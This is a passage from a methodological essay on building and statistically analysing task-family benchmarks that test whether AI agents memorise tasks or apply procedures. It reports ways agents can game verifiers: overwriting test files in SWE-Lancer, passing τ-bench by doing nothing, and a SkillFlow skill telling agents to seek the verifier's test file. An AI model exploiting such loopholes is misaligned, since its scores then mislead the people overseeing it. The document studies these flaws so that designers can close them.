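*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that renamed agents' tools) varied the size of tables while keeping the question fixed. Experts wrote a program for each question that calculates the correct answer for a table of any size, so the researchers could produce tables of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens without writing new solutions. Some of these tables contained faulty data. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero at 16,000 tokens when models had to answer by reasoning in text, but stayed fairly stable when the same models could run Python code.

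The models working in text tended to go through a table row by row. They did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow tables with many, even when the total amount of text was the same. They had trouble repeating a calculation many times without error, which few people would call memorisation. When the models used code, the number of rows mattered little.

Code helps less when the agent has to read and judge every item. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) measured how well models answer questions about collections of social-media texts. All types of model did worse on counts and other numerical summaries once the input exceeded 500 texts, while the stronger models lost little on yes-or-no questions. A program can add up a column of sales of any length, but it can't easily decide which of 1,000 posts are sarcastic. Adding rows therefore makes a task much harder if the rows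 are customer complaints, but only slightly harder if they are entries in a stock table.

Sometimes an agent can't load the data. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about financial spreadsheets, GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't process 6 of the 24 files because they were too long. Its accuracy was 34% on the questions it could attempt and 25% when the others counted as failures. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an older model, but any model will hit its limit if the designer adds enough data.

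Time limits can cause a similar problem when the data grows, because an agent could write the right query and still run out of time. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) reports that one database query took 13.3 times as long to run when the data grew a hundredfold. Designers who add data should either extend the limit or report timeouts separately.

Large scale need not be a problem if the data are well organised. McMillan tested Claude models on finding the right tables in databases of up to 10,000 tables. The models were nearly perfect up to 1,000 tables described in one file, and highly accurate at 10,000 when the description was split into files of about 250 tables each. The largest test had a thousand times as many tables as the smallest, but splitting the description limited how much the agent had to read for each question. A designer who reports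 only the number of rows or tables leaves out much of what determines the difficulty.

### Noise and faulty data

The designer can add noise by damaging the data the agent needs, or by leaving that data intact and surrounding it with material the agent doesn't need.

In RADAR, Gu and colleagues insert faults into data tables: missing values, obviously bad values such as "9999", implausible outliers, inconsistent formats, and contradictions such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts. They keep a repaired version of each damaged table and use it to determine the correct answer. Each fault affects at most 10% of the rows, and an agent that ignores it gets the wrong answer or an error.

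The repair determines whether the answer changes. If a person's body-mass index is missing, the agent can recalculate it from height and weight, which restores the original table and answer. If a taxi fare is negative, the agent may have to drop the ride, which can change the average. An agent that had memorised the original answer would therefore pass some of the damaged versions.

OpenAI's o4-mini, with access to code, answered all 53 questions correctly on clean tables of one standard size. On tables with faults, its accuracy was:

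| Fault | Accuracy of o4-mini with code |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Outliers | 83% |
| Inconsistent formats | 79% |
| Bad values | 55% |
| Missing values | 51% |
| Contradictions | 41% |

These drops are large, especially since the instructions told the models to watch for all five types of fault. But they don't show that o4-mini had memorised the clean tasks, because detecting a contradiction between two columns is a skill the clean tasks didn't require. A model could know how to calculate an average fare without being good at spotting such contradictions.

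Accuracy varied with the type of repair. With code, o4-mini got 68% of the answers right when it had to drop rows and 45% when it had to work out the correct values from other rows or columns. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 67% and 31%. When Gu and colleagues read the transcripts, they found models applying generic routines, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without necessarily identifying what was wrong. The models were reusing a procedure where it doesn't apply. A test that required only deletion would have missed this, because the routine gives the right answer when the row should be deleted. Working out a value is probably also harder than deleting a row, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

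The workflow for SkillFlow's stock-replenishment family already includes a step for removing duplicates and invalid rows, so adding duplicates to a task doesn't change the written procedure. But if the data in earlier tasks contained neither, the agent would have had no reason to learn that step, and its failure on a later task would show only that the practice tasks didn't cover it.

### Learning from noisy tasks

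When agents write skills from their own work, clutter can also affect later tasks, because a mistake on one task can end up in a skill. Yu, Luo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 (*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*), using three methods of learning skills, two models and tasks from six benchmarks, including SkillFlow. They added noise during either learning or testing, and froze the skills before the test.

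Two of the four types of noise change the surface of the task. One adds unnecessary text to the request, such as a true but irrelevant detail. The other adds material to the files or pages the agent searches, including records that closely resemble the right ones. Both leave the correct answer and the evidence for it intact. The agent has more to look through, but the limit on its number of interactions stays the same.

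Learning from clean tasks raised the average score on clean test tasks from 66.3% to 71.1%. Learning from tasks with extra material raised it only to 67.5%, about a quarter of that gain, and learning from requests with extra text raised it to 68.3%. SkillFlow was the most sensitive of the six benchmarks. The relative losses look large partly because the clean gain was under five points, but noise during learning lowered scores in 23 of 24 combinations of method, model and noise.

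The other two types leave the tasks unchanged and damage the agent's records of its work. Yu and colleagues deleted about a quarter of the text in the logs, or attached the outcome of one attempt to the log of another. The losses were similar. This suggests that learning from experience is fragile in general, and that surface clutter is one of several things that can disrupt it.

The most useful result for designers of task families comes from a smaller experiment that tested one learning method (ACE) with one model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on one set of spreadsheet tasks.

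| Skills | Clean test tasks | Requests with extra text | Files with extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Learned from clean tasks | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned from requests with extra text | 74.6% | 71.3% | – |
| Learned from files with extra material | 74.2% | – | 70.0% |

Without skills, the agent did slightly better on the noisy versions than on the clean ones, so the noisy versions were not noticeably harder for this model. With skills from clean tasks, it scored 11 to 13 points lower on the noisy versions than on the clean ones. It also did worse on the noisy versions than it had without skills. The simplest explanation is that the skills included something that worked only on clean tasks.

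This comparison is much better evidence of dependence on surface details than a falling score alone, because the agent without skills shows how hard the variants are. It would be good to repeat it with other methods and tasks, as differences of a few points here could be luck. Practising on noisy tasks did not help. The agent scored 71.3% on requests with extra text when it had learned its skills from such requests, and 77.5% when it had learned them from clean ones.

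### Instruction wording

Rewording a request is, in principle, the purest surface edit. It should reveal an agent that recognises a task by its phrasing and repeats a stored solution, or that loads a skill only when it sees certain words. In practice, designers often also add, remove or corrupt information when they reword a request.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent experiment on what agents read. The experiment edits the user's request, the notes on how to do the task, the earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each is edited in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error, which makes 12 kinds of edit. The experiment ran ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves using many software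 applications. Every task had one edited version of each kind.

| Benchmark | Average score, original tasks | Average score, edited tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, but the size of the drop varied widely. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47. Each model's original score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so one Toolathlon task changes it by four points. The average losses are therefore more reliable than the ranking of models.

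The edits that remove information should not count as surface changes. Xu and colleagues instruct the model that writes these edits to remove something the agent needs, so the agent must notice the gap and either find the information elsewhere or ask the user, who can supply it. The final answer stays the same, but the procedure has an extra operation.

In one case, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a target that earns 466 million dollars. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The edit deletes the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open. The agent didn't look for the figure or ask for it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097 million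 dollars, which is the price of the target.

Failing to notice missing information is a serious mistake, but it should not be counted as part of a surface gap. The distinction affects the overall results. In the five models for which Xu and colleagues could compare all 12 kinds of edit, removing information from the user's request did far more damage on Toolathlon than any other kind. On APEX-Agents, the most damaging kind was irrelevant additions, which are much closer to a true surface change.

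Deliberate errors should also be sorted by whether they change the task. A typo or changed capitalisation in a request does not, as long as the agent can still tell what the user meant. A false description of a tool does, because the agent has to discover that its documentation is wrong. With Tencent's model Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. There were only about 20 cases of each. Believing a plausible description is not evidence that an agent memorised anything.

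Edits can make an agent use more tokens even when it completes the task. Successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average after the edits, but the median barely changed because a few runs became extremely long while most stayed about the same. Designers could compare token use in successful runs to measure whether an edit changes the amount of work, and should look at the whole distribution.

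Neither this experiment nor Yu and colleagues' isolates the effect of stating the same facts in different words. To test whether phrasing alone matters, a designer would have to write paraphrases with exactly the same information and check them against the original line by line. Even moving the threshold from the first sentence to the last could be worth testing separately.

### Difficulty

Difficulty is the least clear example of a surface change, because the exceptions and branches that SkillFlow allows add new steps to the procedure. A designer can largely avoid this by making tasks harder only through more of the same work.

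*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DataScope, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone through its screen. An agent might have to copy every expense of a certain type into another app while ignoring distractors, which are similar expenses that don't qualify. The benchmark has 32 task templates, each with a version at three levels, for a total of 96 tasks in 14 apps. Higher levels have more entries to process and more distractors, but the types of operation stay the same. The average number of distractors for each correct entry rises from 1.39 to 3.22.

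The strongest system they tested combined GPT-5.2 with a second model that located buttons and fields on the screen.

| Level | Tasks completed | Completion rate | Score for handling the right entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6 of 32 | 18.8% | 38.4 |
| Middle | 2 of 32 | 6.2% | 21.3 |
| Highest | 1 of 32 | 3.1% | 13.2 |

It would be tempting to conclude that the system had learned to do small tasks only. But a fall in the completion rate is what one should expect from any agent that makes occasional mistakes. If an agent handles each entry correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task with *n* entries with probability

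*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that gets each entry right 95% of the time completes 77% of tasks with five entries and 36% of tasks with 20. Its surface gap would be 41 points, even though it applies the same procedure equally well to every entry.

The score in the last column gives credit for individual entries, so it should be less sensitive to the length of the task. It also fell sharply, which suggests that GPT-5.2's system became worse at handling each entry, perhaps because it lost track of what it had done. But part of the fall would have happened even if the system had handled each entry as well as before, because an agent that wrongly accepts one distractor in ten makes more mistakes when there are more distractors. Reporting missed entries and wrongly accepted distractors as separate rates would remove this effect.

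Most of the other agents completed none of the 32 tasks at any level, so their completion rates can't show how the extra entries affected them. Liu and colleagues would have needed an easier starting level to measure that. Still, their design is a good model for other families because readers can count the entries and distractors to see how much harder a variant should be, which they can't do if a variant is described only as having "more exception rules".

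## Producing variants and checking them

Every variant needs its own instruction, files, correct answer and verifier, and a mistake in any of these can make a competent agent fail or an incompetent one pass. Some designers use language models to write the variants, some adapt existing tasks, and some write a program to generate the variants.

### One model builds and another criticises

Zhao and colleagues took 46 of SkillFlow's 64 starting tasks from GDPval, a collection of real-world work tasks, and the other 18 from SkillsBench, which measures how much skills help agents. They left out tasks that were very narrow or simple, needed an outside network service or were hard to verify. They also gathered more than 8,000 public skills, kept 2,318, and attached to each task the five to ten skills most similar to it as reference material.

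Thirty procedures survived the screening. Zhao and colleagues tried to build a family around each of them:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex, the builder, received the procedure, the starting task and the matching skills. It wrote four new tasks, each with its files, environment, solution and verifier.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, the critic, ran the tasks in their environments. It judged whether they followed the procedure, became gradually harder, could be solved and had correct verifiers.
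3. The builder revised the tasks until the critic approved them. After more than five rejections, Zhao and colleagues abandoned the family.
4. The two models went through the same loop again to add four or five tasks.
5. Human reviewers looked for hints in the instructions, faulty logic, broken environments and an unreasonable order of difficulty, and sent families with problems back for manual revision.

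This produced the benchmark's 166 tasks. The models wrote more than 200 candidates, and Zhao and colleagues report removing 33 for broken environments, ambiguity, wrong difficulty order or departures from the procedure. (The figures don't quite add up, since 166 and 33 make 199.)

The human reviewers found no fatal environment errors and kept all 20 families after revision. This could mean that the two models' work was good or that the reviewers missed errors. Adding a few deliberately broken tasks to the review set and counting how many the reviewers caught would help to distinguish these explanations.

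A builder that writes the instruction, the solution and the verifier can make the same mistake in more than one of them. Suppose the instruction asks for products with less than ten days of cover, but the solution and the verifier both include products with exactly ten. The solution passes, while an agent that follows the instruction fails. The critic will notice only if it compares the code with the instruction or solves the task independently.

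Both models were also among the 11 that Zhao and colleagues later tested. A critic that rejects tasks it finds confusing could give itself an advantage. The critic, Opus 4.6, did get the highest score without skills, 63%, but it may have been the strongest model anyway. The builder scored only 52%, behind Kimi K2.5 at 55%, although it had written solutions for these tasks. A model can build tasks that it often fails because writing a task around a known answer is easier than solving one from scratch. Building a few families with a different pair of models would show whether the choice of builder and critic affects the ranking.

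### Adapting existing tasks

Zhu and colleagues built SkillTransferBench from six benchmarks that cover terminal work, programming, spreadsheets and office software. Experts worked with agents to put the tasks into a common format and to remove inconsistencies between the descriptions, files and scoring programs, such as differences in rounding or the order of results.

They then formed families in two ways. Where several tasks already shared a goal, they grouped those tasks and revised the instructions and tests to match. Otherwise, they started from one task, recorded its goal and the permitted changes, and wrote new cases within those limits. Grouped tasks are less likely to share one author's habits, but they may differ in unintended ways. Expanding a single task gives the designer more control, but all the cases may inherit the original task's quirks.

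The reference solutions and private tests stay outside the agent's workspace. Each case needs at least three separate checks, so that a failure gives some indication of what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues started with 444 cases in 37 families and kept 408 in 35.

SkillTransferBench also requires tasks to go beyond mechanical edits. This excludes low-effort variants, but also variants that change only a surface detail, such as the names. The benchmark is therefore better suited to testing whether a skill transfers widely than to identifying which surface detail an agent depends on.

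In SkillLearnBench, Zhong and colleagues made the variants by hand. They rewrote requests as exam questions, generated new gameplay videos for an object-counting task, and added irrelevant stock files to a charting task. When an edit, such as a new departure city in a travel-planning task, changed the answer, they ran the original solution script under the new conditions to calculate the new answer.

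Reusing the script saves a lot of work and helps keep the calculation the same across variants. However, any bug in the script will affect every answer it produces, so an agent that makes the same error will pass and an agent that works correctly will fail. To catch such bugs, a second person could solve a few variants without looking at the script.

### Filling templates from a random seed

A designer who wants hundreds of variants can write a template, which is a task with slots for the parts that change, for example "List the products in [file] that will run out in less than [threshold] days". A program draws a threshold and a stock table at random, fills the slots and calculates the answer. Other researchers can recreate the same task by using the same random seed, the number that determines the draws.

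Among earlier benchmarks, AndroidWorld fills in templates for phone tasks, and ScienceWorld varies details such as the substance an agent must boil in a simulated science experiment. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a template from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in which the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The template has three versions, with different diners and shares.

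Random draws can produce useless tasks. If the threshold is one day and every product will last longer, the correct list is empty, and an agent may pass by doing nothing. If yes and no are equally likely answers, about half the variants will have the same answer as the original. The generator should therefore check each draw and discard any whose answer is empty or matches the original's.

A seed may also fail to fix every detail of a task. Abrich tested WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, by comparing pairs of runs that started from the same seed. In one type of task, WorkArena gave the hardware a new serial number on each run, so the paired tasks weren't identical and Abrich had to leave out 27 pairs.

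### What each check can catch

However designers make their variants, they need to test the tasks before they test any agents.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution passes | Impossible tasks, broken environments, wrong expected answers | A verifier that accepts wrong work or rejects a different correct solution |
| The verifier rejects deliberately wrong work | A verifier that is too lenient | Errors that nobody thought to try |
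| The instruction gives no hint of the method | Tasks that only require following directions | Hints in file names or sample outputs |
| Difficulty follows the stated order | Easy late tasks that make an agent appear to have learned | Difficulty that reviewers can't see |
| Agents rarely succeed without the skill | Tasks too easy to show any benefit | Tasks that are hard for unrelated reasons |
| An agent succeeds with the skill | Skills that leave out something essential | A lucky success |

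SkillFlow's check for hints is narrow. Reviewers made sure that instructions didn't reveal which skill to use, but an instruction can give away most of the procedure without naming a skill. In one published task, the agent must complete a workbook about hospital beds. The instruction divides the work into three steps, lists the acceptable combinations of lookup functions, and gives both the formula for patient flow and the function to use for the weighted average.

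An agent could pass this task without working out the procedure for itself. The difficult part was that the software library the agent used can write formulas into a spreadsheet but doesn't calculate their results, so a verifier that reads the results finds empty cells. The skill saved after the task deals largely with this problem. It is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can work out how to calculate weighted indicators.

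The same skill includes an instruction for future agents to look for the verifier's test file before they start. It also covers the case where no such file exists, so it isn't proof that agents could read the tests, but it is a reason for designers to keep the tests out of agents' reach.

Designers can check the order of difficulty by measuring success rates as well as by review. Zhao and colleagues ran 11 models on every task without skills, which gives 220 results for each of the first eight positions in a family. If success rates don't fall from one position to the next, the intended order of difficulty is probably wrong.

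### Testing whether a task needs the skill

SkillLearnBench has the most informative of these checks, because it tests each task with and without a human-written skill. Zhong and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents could do without the skill. They dropped one about finding fake citations, since an agent only has to search for each title and compare the results. Before dropping a task like this, they tried similar data, different wording and unusual cases to make sure it was easy in general.

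The remaining instances had to meet the two conditions described earlier: at most five successes in ten runs without the skill, and at least one success with it. If an agent's true success rate without the skill is *p*, the probability that an instance meets the first condition is

P(*X* ≤ 5) = Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>5</sup> C(10, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>10−*k*</sup>

where *X* is the number of successes and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten runs succeed.

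| True success rate without the skill | Chance of meeting the first condition |
|---|---|
| 30% | 95% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 15% |

An instance that agents solve 60% of the time therefore has a fair chance of being included. The rule is much stricter for a whole task, because every instance must meet it. If a task had five instances, each with a true solve rate of 60%, all five would meet the rule less than 1% of the time, unless the designers replaced any that failed it.

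The second condition is much weaker. Suppose an agent solves an instance 10% of the time whether or not it has the skill. It will almost certainly meet the first condition. If the designers allow ten attempts with the skill, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. The instance would then count as depending on a skill that makes no difference. A better rule would require the same number of runs with and without the skill, and a minimum difference between the two success rates.

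Zhong and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether the human-written skills were easy to find and effective, and rewrote those that weren't. The same model then solved the tasks in the main experiments. This probably made the human-written skills look somewhat better than they would have with another model, though not by enough to explain the whole improvement.

### Verifiers that accept wrong work

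*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that agents could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and seven had flaws in their checks for whether an agent had succeeded.

Some of the resulting errors were large. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The verifier counts these tasks as successes if the booking records stay the same. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

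Errors also made scores too low. OSWorld tests agents that use a computer through its screen, and 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke when websites changed. This lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

These two kinds of error have opposite effects on a surface gap. An agent that passes 80% of sound originals and 60% of sound variants has a gap of 20 points. If 38% of the tasks in each group accept anything, the scores become 87.6% and 75.2%, and the gap shrinks to 12.4 points. But if 28% of the variants are broken and all the originals work, an agent that can do every task will show a gap of 28 points, so careless production of variants can look exactly like memorisation.

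The simplest protection is to test each verifier on some incorrect work. Abrich did this by making one deliberate edit to a correct solution, running it, and inspecting the saved records independently before looking at the verifier's decision. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which work was missing or wrong. They were less reliable when an agent did the requested work and then did something extra.

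Abrich repeated the last action of the correct solution in 48 AppWorld tasks. The tests accepted 39 of these runs, but in 33 of them the repetition added no recorded change. In the other six, it created a duplicate: a second payment request to the same coworker or a second copy of a song in a queue. These six tasks were the three variants of each of two templates, because variants from the same template have the same gap in their tests. A test that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions.

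WorkArena had a similar problem with forms. A script on the page is meant to detect when an agent changes a field not named in the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and the warning disappears. When Abrich ran the verifier once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs in which the agent filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these changes, but not those made to a text field filled in last.

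Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results don't measure how common such loopholes are. AppWorld's tests and WorkArena's form verifier were good at confirming that the requested change was made, but worse at confirming that nothing else had changed. An agent that paid every supplier twice could get a perfect score from a verifier with the same weakness.

Another of Abrich's tests, which is particularly useful for task families, is to submit the correct solution for one task to the verifier of a task that differs in a single parameter. The verifiers rejected all 43 such solutions in AppWorld and all 75 in WorkArena, so an agent that had memorised the solution to one of these tasks would have failed its sibling. Designers who already have a reference solution for each variant can run this test with almost no extra work, and it would reveal any renamed task whose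 verifier still accepts the old answer.

### Choosing tasks by how models perform

Even when every task is sound, the way designers select tasks can create differences that aren't real. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The designers run it once and keep the 50 tasks it failed. They then give it a useless skill and run it again on those 50, and it passes about 25. It would have passed about as many without the skill, but the comparison makes the skill appear to have raised its success rate from 0 to 50%.

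Choosing tasks that the agent solved creates a false surface gap in the same way. The originals have a recorded success rate of 100%, while equally difficult variants have a rate of about 50%, even though the agent has memorised nothing. Researchers can remove this error by discarding the runs they used for selection and testing the originals again alongside the variants. Requiring many successes before selecting a task reduces the error, because the selection then depends less on luck.

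New runs don't make the comparison between models fair, however. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 60 of 100 tasks, and both solve 40 of the same ones. If the designers keep only the 40 tasks that A fails, B will solve 20 of them. A will score 0% and B 50%, although they were equally good on the full set. Designers who want hard tasks should choose them with models that won't be compared, or at least with several models of different kinds.

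SkillTransferBench uses a mild form of selection. For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept only families with at least five verified held-out cases and at least two imperfect results without a skill, which left 22 of the 35 families and 155 held-out cases. They kept the easy cases within those families, so it is possible to see whether a skill does harm. The average gain still applies only to families where the agent had room to improve, so a company whose agents already do well on most of their work should expect a smaller gain.

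Without such selection, a test may have no room to show a benefit. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents write skills that help them on the same tasks later. Using an agent program called nanobot, GPT-5.4 scored 96.1% without skills, so even a perfect skill could have added only 3.9 points. It scored 96.7% and 96.2% with two kinds of self-written skills. We can't tell from these scores whether the skills were useless or were good but not needed.

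A surface gap, by contrast, is limited by a low pass rate on the originals. An agent that passes 10% of the originals can't have a gap of more than 10 points, even if all its successes came from memory. Tasks that leave plenty of room to show learning are therefore poor at exposing memorisation, so a benchmark meant to detect both needs originals of intermediate difficulty.

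## Calculating the gap and its error

Even when the tasks are sound, a score can fall by chance or because the variants are slightly harder than the originals. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported the most widely discussed score drop of this kind, but the result looked much weaker after other researchers examined both possibilities. Readers will need a few formulas to follow that dispute.

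### Scoring tasks and scoring families

Suppose a benchmark has *F* families, each with one original task and several variants. For family *f*, let *o*<sub>f</sub> be the success rate on the original and *v*<sub>f</sub> the average success rate on the variants. The surface gap is

*G* = (1/*F*) Σ<sub>f</sub> (*o*<sub>f</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>)

Averaging within each family before averaging across families gives every family the same weight. Otherwise, a family with 40 variants would count ten times as much as a family with four, although each tests only one procedure.

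The share of families in which an agent solves every variant helps show whether it makes occasional mistakes in every family or fails some families completely, which an average can't show. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks, and each family has eight tasks. If its successes are independent, it solves a whole family with probability 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%. If it always solves either all eight or none, it solves 80% of families. An agent near 17% makes scattered mistakes, while an agent near 80% has most of the procedures and lacks the rest.

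AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, has long reported a similar figure, called a scenario score. An agent gets credit for a scenario only if it completes all the variants, usually three. An agent that completes half the tasks could have a scenario score anywhere from 12.5% to 50%. WebArena, an early benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, also has several tasks from each template, so researchers can group its results the same way.

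The share of fully solved families falls as families get larger, so comparing this share between benchmarks without checking their family sizes would be a mistake.

### Subtracting the fall of a reference model

If the variants are harder than the originals, every model will have a surface gap. Researchers can try to remove this effect by testing a reference model that can't have memorised the originals. Here is an invented example:

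| Model | Originals | Variants | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Reference | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

The difference in differences is the suspect's fall minus the reference's fall:

(80 − 62) − (70 − 64) = 12 points

The 12 points are evidence of memorisation only if the suspect would also have fallen by about six points had it not memorised anything. So the reference must not have seen the originals, which is hard to establish for a model whose training data are secret. It must also find the surface change about as hard as the suspect does. If the designer replaces spreadsheets with scans and the reference reads scans better than the suspect, the reference's score will fall less and the suspect will appear to have memorised something. Both models need the same tools, instructions and time limits. Gu and colleagues came close to this kind of comparison when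 they tried their renamed tools on models they had not trained on the tasks.

The two models should also start from similar scores, because a six-point fall is a different change in the odds of success at different starting scores. The reference's odds fell from 70:30 to 64:36, a factor of 0.76. If the odds of a suspect that starts at 98% fall by the same factor, its score will drop by only 0.6 points. Subtracting the reference's six points from the suspect's fall would therefore hide a good deal of memorisation.

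### Published seeds and fresh ones

When a program generates the tasks, the designer can make a cleaner comparison that doesn't need a reference model. The designer draws two sets of random seeds, publishes the tasks from one set, keeps the tasks from the other secret, and later tests new models on both. Because the same program made both sets of tasks, they differ in difficulty only by chance. If a new model scores 75% on the published tasks and 66% on the secret ones, and there are enough tasks to rule out luck, it has probably learned something from the published ones.

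It is still worth testing an older model, trained before publication, as a check. It should do equally well on both sets, and if it doesn't, one set happens to be easier.

This comparison detects only knowledge of the particular tasks the designer published. If the program always puts the amounts in the third column, an agent that always adds up that column will do equally well with both sets of seeds. The comparison also does not work when people wrote the originals and a program made only the variants, because the two groups can then differ systematically, which was a problem in GSM-Symbolic.

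### How much information variants carry

A benchmark with 20 families of eight tasks each has 160 tasks but only 20 procedures. If an agent can't match invoices to payments, it will probably fail most of the eight invoice tasks, so researchers who have seen two or three failures learn little from the eighth.

The within-family correlation, *ρ*, measures this overlap. It is 0 if success on one task says nothing about the others in its family, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With *m* tasks per family, the design effect is

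*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

and *n* tasks carry as much information as *n*/*D* independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, *D* = 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the 160 tasks are worth about 52.

For a success rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*D*/*n*)

The table gives the margin at a success rate of 60%.

| Within-family correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% margin |
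|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 94 | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 52 | 13 points |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 31 | 17 points |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 21 points |

A researcher who treats the tasks as independent will therefore report a margin of 8 points when it should be 13. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of variants in each family reduces the margin only from 13.4 to 12.6 points, while doubling the number of families reduces it to 9.5. With 20 families, the margin would still be about 12 points even with unlimited variants. Designers should therefore spend their effort on new families, even though variants are easy to generate.

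### Pairing, repeated runs and resampling

The margin of error for the gap must account for the originals and variants coming from the same families. Some families are hard in any form, and subtracting within each family removes that shared difficulty. Suppose success rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 35 points, for both originals and variants, while the gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 20 families, the paired standard error is 30/√20 = 6.7 points, which gives a margin of about 13. Treating originals and variants as unrelated samples would give a margin of about 22. A gap of 15 points would therefore be distinguishable from zero only in the paired analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on the same questions.

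A difference in differences is less precise than either gap alone because it combines the errors of both. If each gap has a margin of 13 points and their errors are unrelated, the margin on the difference is about 18 points, so the 12-point excess in the invented example could easily be luck. Pairing the two models family by family usually narrows this margin, but a convincing result may still need a hundred families or more.

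Agents also vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences per task. Across all the models, 60% of the divergences between runs began in the first two steps.

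Repeated runs matter most for the originals, since each family has only one. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 originals, running each one once gives a score with a margin of error of about 22 points from run-to-run luck alone. Ten runs of each reduce that to about seven points. The variants need fewer repeats because each family has eight to average.

Researchers can handle all of this at once by resampling whole families, a form of the bootstrap:

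1. Draw 20 families at random from the 20, allowing repeats. Keep each family's original, variants and runs together.
2. Calculate the surface gap for this sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Zhu and colleagues do this for SkillTransferBench. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. In the example with 20 families, ignoring the correlation would make the standard error 43% too small.

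Testing many models increases the risk of false positives. If 20 models have no real gap, a test at the usual 5% level will flag one of them on average. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such a correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

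### What GSM-Symbolic did

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics questions, with 1,319 in its test set. Mirzadeh and colleagues were concerned that models had seen the questions in training, so they turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question. The method is that of a task family, although the models gave single answers rather than working as agents.

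In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces each number with a range and adds conditions so that the sums still work out. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

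Most models did worse on the variants. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, and Mathstral-7b, a model trained for mathematics, fell from 80% to 74%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores stayed closer to the originals when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Memorisation could explain this, because a memorised answer is still correct when only the names change but usually wrong when the numbers do. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes could also explain it.

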